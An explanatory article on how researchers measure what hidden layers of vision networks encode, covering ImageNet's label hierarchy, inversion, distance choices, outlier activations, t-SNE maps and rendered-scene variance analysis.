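# How to find out what the hidden layers of vision networks encode about the world

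## What it means to ask what a hidden layer encodes

A vision network is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns an answer about it, usually the name of an object in the picture. The hidden layers are the steps in between, and each one calculates a new list of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers should mean. Training adjusts millions of parameters until the network's answers are right, and the numbers in the hidden layers are a by-product. Researchers who study hidden layers want to know which facts about the pictured world these numbers carry, and at what depth. For example, they might ask whether a layer separates dogs from cars, or whether it still records the colour of the background.

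### From one photograph to a cloud of points

Take a photograph of a flamingo and feed it to AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, give the dimensions of a close copy. The photograph enters as 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, about 155,000 numbers. The first layer is convolutional: it slides a small grid of weights (a filter, here 11 pixels wide) across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A further step sets negative sums to zero. One filter therefore produces one map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. The first layer has 96 channels and the fifth has 256, and by the fifth each number depends on a patch of the photograph 163 pixels wide. Two layers of 4,096 numbers follow, each number drawing on the whole image, and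 then a last layer of 1,000 numbers, one score per class. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) gives the convolutional step as

$$F_{\ell+1} = \varphi(W_\ell * F_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ is the set of maps in layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ the filters, $*$ the sliding sum, $b_\ell$ a constant offset and $\varphi$ a simple function such as the one that zeroes negative values.

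Each of these numbers is an *activation*. The *representation* of the flamingo in a layer is the vector of all P activations that the layer produces for it. A *unit* is one coordinate of a layer; in a convolutional network, the word means one channel, since the same filter runs over every position. In ResNet152, a 152-layer convolutional network that provides much of the later evidence, P exceeds 100,000 in many layers. Early layers of such networks tend to respond to edges and blobs, middle ones to textures and repeated motifs, and deep ones to the features that best separate the classes. But, as *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* also points out, a single filter seldom matches a single human concept. The evidence for a concept spreads over many channels, which is one reason to study the whole vector as well as its separate units.

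Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025; doctoral thesis dated 2022) analyses one that uses 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Twenty-four blocks then mix information between these vectors by an operation called attention. One extra vector, the *class token*, has no patch of its own. It gathers information about the whole image, and the network computes its answer from it. Doimo uses only the class token as the representation, so P is 1,024 at every depth.

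With N images instead of the one flamingo, each layer holds a cloud of N points in a space with P axes. Doimo mostly uses 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 classes. The images are the same in every layer, and only their positions change. The *nearest neighbours* of an image in a layer are the k images with the closest representations, usually measured by ordinary Euclidean distance. The cloud fills very little of its space. Its *intrinsic dimension* d, the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally, is typically between 10 and 100.

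Closeness between images in raw pixels means little, because the distance adds up differences in brightness and colour, and two dark photographs can be close whatever they show. Closeness in a hidden layer can mean more. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries, so training forces the earlier layers to bring images of one class to the same side. Later layers also depend only on the representation (in a plain chain of layers, at least), so two images with identical representations must get identical answers. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) cites studies in which distance in hidden layers correlated well with human judgements of similarity, although simpler, biologically inspired models matched human perception better when researchers used the models to generate distortions. None of this guarantees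 that distances in a middle layer follow any category a person would recognise, so researchers have to measure whether they do.

### ImageNet and the tree above its classes

Measuring what a hidden layer encodes requires labels for the images, and most studies take them from ImageNet. ImageNet builds on WordNet, a database of English that groups words into *synsets*, one for each concept. The word "crane" belongs to one synset for the bird and another for the machine. WordNet also arranges its concepts in a tree, where birds come under vertebrates, which come under organisms. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The competition described in that paper uses 1,000 of these synsets, chosen so that none is an ancestor of another. Its training set has 1,281,167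 images and its validation set has 50,000. When researchers say a network "was trained on ImageNet", they generally mean this smaller set.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts how the organisers gathered images from the web with provisional labels, then asked paid workers only to confirm that the named object was present, without showing them a list of similar alternatives. Each image in the classification task also has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A neighbour labelled with a different class may therefore still be a sensible match.

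Doimo counts 860 broader concepts above the 1,000 classes. These give every image labels at several levels without extra work. For example, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) tags each image with whichever of 55 general concepts, such as plant, tool or vehicle, are ancestors of its class. The tree has seven concepts at the top, but 95% of the images fall under two of them, artefacts and animals, in a ratio of 55 to 45. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes that only three classes are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. So a layer that splits the data into animals and artefacts reflects the largest division in the data set, and no analysis of these images could reveal much about how a network separates people.

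The tree is a valuable test because ordinary training ignores it. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that none of the convolutional classifiers it examined used the hierarchy in training. The training labels make a Samoyed as different from another breed of dog as from a teapot. If a hidden layer still places the dogs together, the grouping must have come from the images and the way the network learned to sort them.

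### Which pixels, or which facts

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) divides research on explaining convolutional networks into two kinds. One traces an output back to the parts of the input that produced it. The other interprets the intermediate layers in general, without reference to a particular image. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses much the same division.

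The first kind is *attribution*. A common version computes, for each pixel, how fast the score of the chosen class would change if the pixel changed slightly, and displays the results as a saliency map the size of the image. For the flamingo, the map might highlight the neck and beak. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that such maps can mislead. Edge detectors, which don't use the network at all, produce similar-looking maps, and a sound method should fail when someone replaces the network's weights with noise. Even a sound map covers only one image and one answer, so it doesn't show whether the layer places flamingos near other birds. The two kinds of work overlap, since one can compute a saliency map for a hidden unit as easily as for a class score, but the rest of this subject belongs mainly to the second kind.

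An early attempt at the second question was to rebuild the image from its representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi begin with random noise and adjust its pixels step by step until its representation matches that of the original. In symbols they seek the image

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the representation of a candidate image, $\Phi_0$ the one to match, and $R$ a penalty that keeps the result looking like a photograph, for example by discouraging large jumps between adjacent pixels. On their copy of AlexNet, the convolutional layers gave back recognisable photographs that grew blurrier with depth. The layers of 4,096 numbers gave back similar parts in altered arrangements, and from the deepest layers the flamingo returned as several copies at different places and sizes. Those layers keep what the object looks like and lose much of where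 it is. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

These results showed that a great deal of information about an image survives into the deep layers, but it is hard to conclude more from them. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty $R$, the reconstructions still matched the original representations very accurately but barely resembled natural images, so part of a reconstruction's appearance comes from $R$. The method also works on one image at a time, so it cannot show how a layer arranges a whole data set.

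### Three families of method

For that, researchers have mainly used three approaches. Doimo sets the third apart from the other two.

| Approach | What the user supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional maps, such as those of t-SNE | The representations, and settings for the projection | A picture with one dot per image, for a person to inspect |
| Pixel-mask labels, as in Network Dissection | Images in which people have outlined every concept of interest | A concept name for a unit, with a score for how well the two regions match |
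| Direct analysis of the data set's structure | The representations and a distance; class labels only for interpretation | Shared neighbours, intrinsic dimension, and density peaks (groups of images around local maxima of density) |

A map is the quickest to make, but a flat page cannot preserve all the distances in a cloud of points that varies in twenty independent directions, so a gap on the map may not exist in the cloud. Masks give results with names, but they require a lot of hand labelling and can only reveal concepts that someone has outlined. Direct analysis uses the distances in the full space and needs no outlines, but its results are numbers and unnamed groups. To learn that a group consists of birds, someone has to look at the images or compare the group with ImageNet's labels.

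### Present, laid out, used

The word "encodes" covers at least three claims about a layer, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A fact is *present* in a representation if some procedure can recover it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues showed a standard ResNet-50 a photograph of a cat altered to have the skin texture of an elephant. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. Such networks seemed to disregard shape. Hermann and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the frozen layers of two networks to identify the shape in similar images. With 16 shapes to choose from, chance was 6.25%, but the classifiers reached 77.9% accuracy in the convolutional layers of AlexNet and 66.2% late in ResNet-50. Shape was therefore present in both networks, although their answers mostly followed texture.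 When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape only 37.5% of the time for AlexNet and 28.4% for ResNet-50.

A fact is *laid out* if images that share it lie close together, so that the grouping can be found without training a classifier. In ResNet152, Doimo finds two large density peaks at layer 97, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artefacts. Peaks for single classes form only after layer 142, although a linear classifier recovers the 300 classes with an accuracy that rises almost steadily through the layers. So for most of the network's depth, the classes are partly present but not laid out. This is possible because a classifier trained with labels can divide a cloud of even density, while a method that looks for peaks needs a sparse region between them.

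To show that a network *uses* a fact, one has to take the fact away and see what happens. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed cues from the input images. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% after they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling. These results conflict with the usual reading of the elephant-skinned cat. Burgert and colleagues plausibly attribute the conflict to the earlier images, which spread the borrowed texture over the background as well as the object and so made texture the stronger signal. A network's preference between conflicting cues may not show which cue it depends on in ordinary images, where the cues agree.

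For a hidden layer, the corresponding test is to change the activations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if the information can be reliably decoded from it and altering it changes behaviour as expected. They also describe an experiment in which a small network learned to report two unrelated yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and generalised perfectly on both. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Squared distances add up this variance, so neighbours in that layer would mostly share the easy feature, and a map or a cluster analysis could miss the hard one altogether. An earlier account of these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*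 (2024), argues that such biases limit the conclusions of representation analysis without invalidating them. A grouping that appears in the distances is still real, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

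## Choosing the images, the layers and the distance

To look for structure in a hidden layer, a researcher must first choose the images, the layers to read, a way of turning each layer's output into one vector per image, and a distance between vectors. Each choice affects what the analysis can find. The example throughout is the ResNet152 set-up that Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) and that Doimo kept in the later thesis. It uses 90,000 ImageNet images, 300 from each of 300 randomly chosen classes.

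### The images

The images come from ImageNet's training set because the validation set has only 50 per class. Training adjusted the network to classify these training images correctly, so its late layers may separate the classes more widely than they would for new images.

Equal class sizes make the results easier to interpret. For every image, 299 of the 89,999 others share its class, so about 0.3% of randomly drawn neighbours would match. Each class is also large enough that all 30 of the nearest neighbours Doimo usually examines could match. With only ten images per class, at most nine of the 30 could match, however well the layer grouped images by class.

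A distinction that is absent from the images can't appear in the distances, even if the network makes it perfectly. ImageNet's shortage of classes for people is one example of this limit. Sampling classes has a similar but milder effect. A random 300 ImageNet classes will include about one from a family of three, and a single class can't show whether a layer places related classes together. A difference that varies a lot may dominate the distances even if it is of no interest. In the raw pixels, Doimo and colleagues found two main groups, roughly the light images and the dark ones. Very easy data sets are uninformative because the layers have little grouping left to do. Handwritten digits of the same class, for example, are already close together as raw pixels.

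### The layers

Most of ResNet152 consists of four blocks. The channels keep the same size within a block, but from one block to the next their height and width halve and their number doubles. Doimo reads the network mainly at the end of each block, a point the thesis calls a checkpoint.

| Layer | Channels | Positions per channel | Activations, flattened | Activations, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
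| 10 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 256 |
| 34 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 512 |
| 142 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 1,024 |
| 151 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 2,048 |

Where the maps shrink, each number summarises a larger part of the image, and the representation becomes less sensitive to details that don't matter for classification. Other convolutional networks have similar steps, so checkpoints can also be used to line up a 19-layer network with a 152-layer one. In DenseNets, another convolutional family, many connections skip layers within a block, so a layer in the middle of a block doesn't carry everything that later layers use. Doimo found that measurements rose and fell irregularly inside these blocks, but rose steadily when taken only between them.

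Checkpoints can be too far apart, however. In ResNet152, the separation of animals from artefacts appears at layer 97, but there are no checkpoints between layers 34 and 142, so the checkpoints alone would only place the change somewhere in those 108 layers. A sensible procedure is to start with the checkpoints and add layers between any two successive checkpoints that differ.

### From a stack of maps to one vector

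The simplest way to turn a convolutional layer's maps into one vector is to *flatten* them, writing all their numbers in one long row. The alternative is to average each channel over its positions, which leaves one number per channel.

The difference between the two has an exact form. For two images, let $\delta_{cp}$ be the difference between their activations in channel $c$ at position $p$, let $\bar\delta_c$ be its average over the $n$ positions, and expand the square:

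$$\sum_{c,p}\delta_{cp}^2 \;=\; n\sum_c \bar\delta_c^{\,2} \;+\; \sum_{c,p}\left(\delta_{cp}-\bar\delta_c\right)^2$$

The left side is the squared Euclidean distance between the flattened vectors. The first term on the right is $n$ times the squared distance between the averaged vectors. Averaging discards the last term, which measures differences in where the channels respond. If one photograph shows a flamingo on the left and another shows the same flamingo on the right, their flattened vectors can be far apart while their averaged vectors are nearly identical. Averaging can also give the same value for one strong response as for many weak ones.

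ResNet152 contains a natural test of this, because its step from layer 151 to layer 152 is itself a channel average, with no trained weights. Doimo reports that 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours match those in the output layer before this step, and 73% after it. The step also replaces many of the neighbours; 31% remain according to the thesis, and 61% according to the 2020 paper. So averaging not only saves time but also, at this depth, makes the neighbours more like those in the output, as one would expect, since the network was trained with an average there. In earlier layers the next convolution still uses the positions, so averaging there may discard information the network relies on later.

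The saving in computation is large, though. Comparing every pair of $N$ images, each with $P$ activations, takes work proportional to $N^2P$. Doimo reports that computing one distance matrix for about 100,000 images and 500,000 activations takes up to 10 hours. Doubling the height and width of the input images would quadruple that time, while halving the number of images would cut it to a quarter (though estimates of intrinsic dimension can shift with the sample size). Doimo suggests channel averaging and expects it to reduce the computation about a hundredfold, which would cut ten hours to six minutes.

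The thesis uses flattened vectors to look for density peaks in ResNet152, but averages the channels before training linear classifiers on the same layers. This difference could explain some of the gap noted earlier, where classifiers can partly identify the classes well before the layers in which the classes form density peaks. A strict comparison would use the same vectors for both.

### Class token or average

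In the vision transformer that Doimo studies, concatenating the patch tokens and the class token would give 201,728 numbers per image, compared with 1,024 for the class token alone. But the class token starts as the same vector for every image and acquires its content only as attention copies information into it. In the first blocks, distances between class tokens therefore reflect how much information it has received, and may miss information already present in the patch tokens.

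The alternative is to average over the patch tokens, which Doimo considers equally valid. For Image GPT (iGPT), a transformer trained without labels to predict an image pixel by pixel, Doimo averages over all positions. The largest version has 4,096 positions with 1,536 numbers each, and averaging reduces these to a single set of 1,536 numbers.

The most direct comparison of these options used text. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) fed English sentences and their Italian translations to the language model DeepSeek-V3 and tested how well closeness among the English sentences predicted closeness among the Italian ones. Using the last token alone did worst, joining many tokens end to end did better, and averaging them did best. They suggest that the meaning is spread over many tokens, and that averaging helps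 because it removes information about word position, which differs between languages. This is a good reason to average when looking for object categories, which can appear anywhere in a photograph, but not when testing whether a layer records an object's location. For a vision transformer, computing both the class token and the average takes little extra computation, and a disagreement between their results is informative.

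### Euclidean and cosine distance

The Euclidean distance between two vectors $x$ and $y$ is $\|x-y\|$, the length of their difference. Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine distance is one minus this value. If every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2-2\cos(x,y)$, and the two measures give the same neighbours. Otherwise they respond differently to changes in a layer:

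| Change to the layer's vectors | Euclidean neighbours | Cosine neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the whole cloud | Same | Same |
| Multiply every vector by one positive number | Same | Same |
| Add one fixed vector to every image | Same | May change |
| Multiply each image's vector by its own positive number | May change | Same |
| Stretch some units more than others | May change | May change |

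Halving every pixel value in a photograph can produce an image far from the original in Euclidean distance, but the cosine similarity between the two is still 1. Using cosine similarity on raw pixels would therefore probably weaken the split between light and dark images. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether brightness is relevant to the research question.

The last row shows a limitation of both measures. If someone multiplies one unit's output by 100 and divides the next layer's weights on that output by 100, the network gives exactly the same answers, but that unit now dominates the distances. Nearest neighbours therefore depend partly on the scale at which a network stores each feature.

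Doimo uses Euclidean distance, which has the further problem that when the data vary in many directions at once, a few points become *hubs*, appearing among the nearest neighbours of very many others. At layer 34 of ResNet152, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The hubs were mostly simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a plain background, so sharing a neighbour at this depth may be weak evidence of what two images have in common.

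### Unusually large activations

Large vision transformers often produce *outlier tokens*, patch tokens whose vectors are much longer than the rest, usually in plain background. *SiNGER* (2025) reports one with a length of 638, which its correction method reduces to 54.1. The uncorrected token would weigh about twelve times as much as the corrected one in an average over patches.

Outlier tokens from different images also resemble each other. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, compared tokens from 64 ImageNet images inside a middle block of the vision encoder SigLIP-B/16. The mean cosine similarity between images was 0.89 for outlier tokens and 0.26 for ordinary ones. Including outlier tokens in each image's average therefore shifts the averages in nearly the same direction, which raises all the cosine similarities.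 If one image has several outlier tokens and another has none, the Euclidean distance between their averages partly reflects that difference. The outliers emerge in the middle blocks, so a sudden change in an image's neighbours there doesn't necessarily mean that the network has formed a new concept.

Deleting outlier tokens may discard useful information. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which these tokens were poor predictors of their own position or pixels, but a classifier recognised the whole image better from one outlier token than from one ordinary token. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) concludes instead that outlier tokens mainly carry information about background and texture. Its evidence includes automatic captions of the patches that most strongly activate features learned from these tokens. Outlier tokens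 are usually in the background, so such captions would tend to describe background whatever the tokens contained, which makes the classifier results better evidence of what information the tokens hold.

One remedy is to train the network with *registers*, extra tokens that belong to no patch and take over the role of the outliers. *DINOv3* (2025) found that four registers eliminated the outlier patches in a model with 7 billion parameters, and the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet went from 86.4% to 86.6%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons, whose large activations can be moved to an extra token without retraining. Both remedies alter the network, which is awkward if the aim is to describe an existing one. Computing the average with and without the longest tokens shows whether they matter and leaves the network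 unchanged. The cut-off needs some care. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of each model's tokens as outliers, so it flags 2% even in a model whose tokens are all of similar length.

Registers don't help with *outlier channels*, a few units whose values are huge in every patch of every image. *DINOv3* reports that these values grow with depth and that removing the channels from the trained model has little effect on its performance. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) describes a similar pattern in image generators, where the largest channel's value varies little relative to its mean.

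This affects cosine similarity most. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third unit that is 10 for both raises the similarity to 0.99 but leaves the Euclidean distance at 1.41. Subtracting each unit's mean over the data set removes such a constant. If the large unit also varies, even by a small fraction of its mean, it can dominate Euclidean distance too, and then its scale also needs correcting. For the last layer, *DINOv3* recommends the network's own final normalisation, whose trained parameters shrink these channels. For earlier layers, where that step worsened results on some tasks, the paper recommends batch normalisation (rescaling each unit by its mean and spread) or principal component analysis.

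Rescaling also has drawbacks. It gives units that barely activate as much weight as informative ones, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that once standardisation had removed the artificial similarity, cosine values in high dimensions clustered near zero and became hard to tell apart. For text encoders, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) instead removed the ten directions with the most variation. This raised cosine's mean rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 on the nine worst-affected encoders, while removing ten random directions had little effect. Doing the same with ImageNet would be risky, because one of the directions with the most variation in a late layer could well be the one that separates animals from artefacts.

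### Running the analysis

*DADApy* (Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues, 2022) describes a free Python package for the later steps. A short script loads the matrix of vectors, computes the distances, and estimates the intrinsic dimension, the density and its peaks. The package also accepts precomputed distances instead of vectors, so users can choose cosine or any other measure.

DADApy stores only the distances from each point to a set number of neighbours, called maxk. With 90,000 images and maxk at 100, it stores 9 million distances instead of about 4 billion. Glielmo and colleagues report that an ordinary laptop can analyse a million points within minutes, but their timings used points with just two coordinates. When a layer has more than roughly 10,000 activations, as flattened ResNet152 layers do, computing the distances can become the slowest step. The search for density peaks also slows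 down beyond about 50,000 points if maxk stays at 100, because the program finds many spurious peaks and has to merge them. Raising maxk fixes this for the 90,000 images.

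## Drawing the data set in two dimensions

Once every image has a vector, the quickest way to look for structure is to reduce each vector to two coordinates and plot the images as dots. Researchers have made many of their maps of hidden layers with principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE. PCA projects the vectors onto the plane in which they spread out most. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours close together and largely does not preserve longer distances.

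### Principal component analysis

PCA begins by subtracting the mean vector from every image's vector. From the centred vectors $x_i$ it computes the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i x_i^{\top}$$

whose entries record how each pair of units varies together. The eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the cloud varies most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. An image's position on the map is the dot product of $x_i$ with each of the first two eigenvectors.

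A PCA map is an orthogonal projection, so it can shorten distances between points but never lengthen them. Two images that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the layer, but two that touch on the map may still differ greatly along a third axis. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction, so PCA also gives the share of the variance that the map leaves out. PCA depends on the scale of the units' activations, and a single outlier channel can determine the whole first axis.

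### t-SNE and UMAP

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE. It first converts distances in the layer into probabilities. For image $i$, the probability of picking image $j$ as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\|x_i-x_m\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2N}$$

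The width $\sigma_i$ differs from image to image. The user chooses a number called the *perplexity*, and the program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of that image's probabilities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If an image's probabilities were equal for 30 others and zero for the rest, its perplexity would be 30, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours. Images in crowded regions get a small $\sigma_i$ and images in sparse regions a large one. This evens out differences in density, which is one reason the size of a cluster on the map means little.

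On the page, where the dots have positions $y_i$, the probabilities follow a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{m\neq l}(1+\|y_m-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls away slowly. At a distance of 3 it is still at 0.1 of its peak, whereas the curve used in the layer, with $\sigma_i=1$, is down to 0.011. Moderately distant images can therefore move further apart on the page, which relieves the crowding in the middle. Starting from some initial arrangement, the program shifts the dots step by step to reduce

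$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Drawing two near neighbours far apart makes $q_{ij}$ small where $p_{ij}$ is large, which increases the loss a lot. Pairs that are far apart in the layer have a $p_{ij}$ close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the loss wherever they are drawn. Only the requirement that the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 keeps them apart. The procedure stops at a local minimum, so a different starting layout can give a different map.

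UMAP, the other popular method of this family, also pulls neighbours together and pushes dots in general apart. Its attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, so its clusters are more compact and pronounced, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025).

### Maps across layers and training

In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) made early t-SNE maps of two layers of a 16-layer network, using patches of photographs instead of whole ones. In the eighth convolutional layer, neighbouring patches shared a texture or a simple shape, such as fur, water or slanting lines. In the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, they showed the same kind of thing, such as cars, insects or dog faces. But the patches were 60 pixels wide for the eighth layer and 196 for the thirteenth. A small patch seldom has room for a whole car,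 so patch size probably explains part of the difference.

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, went further by measuring how well their maps separated the classes. They used three sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). For each set they trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units. They then drew t-SNE maps of 2,000 images and scored them by *neighbourhood hit*, the fraction of an image's six nearest neighbours on the map that share its class, averaged over all images. A random arrangement would score roughly 10%.

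| Images | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, first hidden layer, trained | 52.8% |
| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% |
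| SVHN | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.4% |

On MNIST, the digits formed clear groups even in a network with random weights, which kept most of the separation already present in the pixels. Without that baseline, a reader might credit training with all the separation in the trained network's map. On SVHN, by contrast, training more than tripled the score in the last hidden layer, and the score also rose from the first hidden layer to the last.

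In the SVHN maps, each digit also seemed to form two clusters, one of dark digits on a light background and the other of light digits on a dark one, a difference the labels did not record. To test whether this difference explained the split, Rauber and colleagues converted the images to edge maps, in which light and dark digits look much the same, and trained both networks again. The double clusters disappeared, as expected if the explanation was right. Accuracy on the test images rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, but this gain could have other causes, because an edge map also removes colour and gradual shading.

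Neighbourhood hit uses distances in the drawing, so a low score can come from either the layer or the drawing. The CIFAR-10 network classified 78.7% of the mapped images correctly, yet its map scored only 53.4%. Rauber and colleagues say that clearly separated classes in a map imply an easy classification task, but poorly separated ones don't imply a hard task. Label overlap avoids this ambiguity by counting neighbours of the same class in the layer itself.

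Maps of different layers can be hard to compare because t-SNE may put the same cluster in opposite corners after a small change in the data. Rauber and colleagues drew the first layer's map from a random start and then used it as the starting arrangement for every layer. On MNIST, the clusters stayed in place through all four layers, and some became tighter with depth. To follow training, they pooled the activations from six stages and drew one map of all 12,000 points.

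### Rendered objects

In the SVHN example, the researchers noticed a fact about the scene by looking at the map and then had to confirm it. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) instead chose the properties of the scene before looking at how the networks represented them. They took 2,896 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, and rendered them with changes in viewpoint, lighting or colour. They call the choice of model within a category its *style*. They ran the images through AlexNet, VGG CNN-S and a network with AlexNet's design that was trained to recognise places. In each network, they recorded the pooled output of the last convolutional layer and the outputs of the two fully connected layers after it.

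A plain PCA map of the rendered cars or chairs was hard to interpret because it mixed viewpoint with style. They therefore split the representation first. Let $F(\theta)$ be the centred representation of the image with settings $\theta$, for example one car seen from one angle. Averaging $F$ over all the images that share a setting of factor $k$ gives the part due to that setting, $F_k(\theta_k)$. Whatever the sum of these parts fails to explain is a residual $\Delta$:

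$$F(\theta)=\sum_k F_k(\theta_k)+\Delta(\theta),\qquad \operatorname{var}(F)=\sum_k\operatorname{var}(F_k)+\operatorname{var}(\Delta)$$

The second equation holds because the terms are uncorrelated when the images cover every combination of settings. Suppose a single unit responds to car A with 1 from the side and 3 from the front, and to car B with 5 and 11. The mean is 5 and the variance is 14. Car A's average response is 3 below the mean and car B's is 3 above, so style accounts for 9 of the variance. The side views average 2 below the mean and the front views 2 above, so viewpoint accounts for 4. The remaining 1 is residual, because turning the car from side to front raises the response by 2 for car A and by 6 for car B, whereas a sum of separate style and viewpoint effects would raise it equally for both.

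For VGG CNN-S, averaged over the five categories and over experiments with rotation, position and size, the shares of the variance were:

| | Last convolutional layer, pooled | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 21.2% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Style | 26.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Residual | 52.4% | 39.3% | 31.5% |

So in deeper layers, viewpoint explains less of the variance, style explains more, and the features come closer to a simple sum of the two. The other two networks showed the same pattern. It also held for images of a black rectangle on a white background, which are very different from the training data. In AlexNet, the rectangle's position fell from 49.8% of the variance to 33.9% over these layers, while its proportions rose from 9.5% to 37.0%.

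The effect of colour depended on the task a network was trained for. In the second fully connected layer, background colour accounted for 35.1% of the variance in the network trained on places, but only 14.4% in AlexNet and 14.3% in VGG CNN-S. The object's own colour accounted for 24.0% in AlexNet and 25.0% in VGG CNN-S. This is plausibly because, as Aubry and Russell also suggest, background colour helps to identify a beach or a forest but is much less useful for identifying a chair.

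These shares depend on which objects and settings the experimenter includes. *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* reports that rotation accounts for 26.8% of the variance for cars in AlexNet's second fully connected layer but 4.1% for chairs, partly because the chair models are much more varied. Layers can safely be compared on the same images, but a single percentage is not a fixed property of the network. A layer can also retain information about rotation when rotation accounts for little of its variance. When Aubry and Russell matched photographs of chairs to rendered ones by similarity in AlexNet, the match had the right orientation to within 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs using the convolutional layer, and for 39% and 26% using the next two. Random guesses would succeed about 11% of the time if the chairs faced all directions equally often. The decline is consistent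 with the variance shares and shows the same trend in real photographs, but even the deepest of the three layers retains some information about orientation.

### Why rendered scenes are more direct than class labels

A class label records one fact about a photograph, but that fact occurs together with others. A layer that groups pictures of boats may be responding to the water. With a renderer, the experimenter can change only the camera angle, so any change in the representation must come from the angle. The renderer's settings are also facts about the scene itself, such as the position of the lamp, whereas a label like "Samoyed" is a category imposed by people, and most of what it covers never varies independently in the data.

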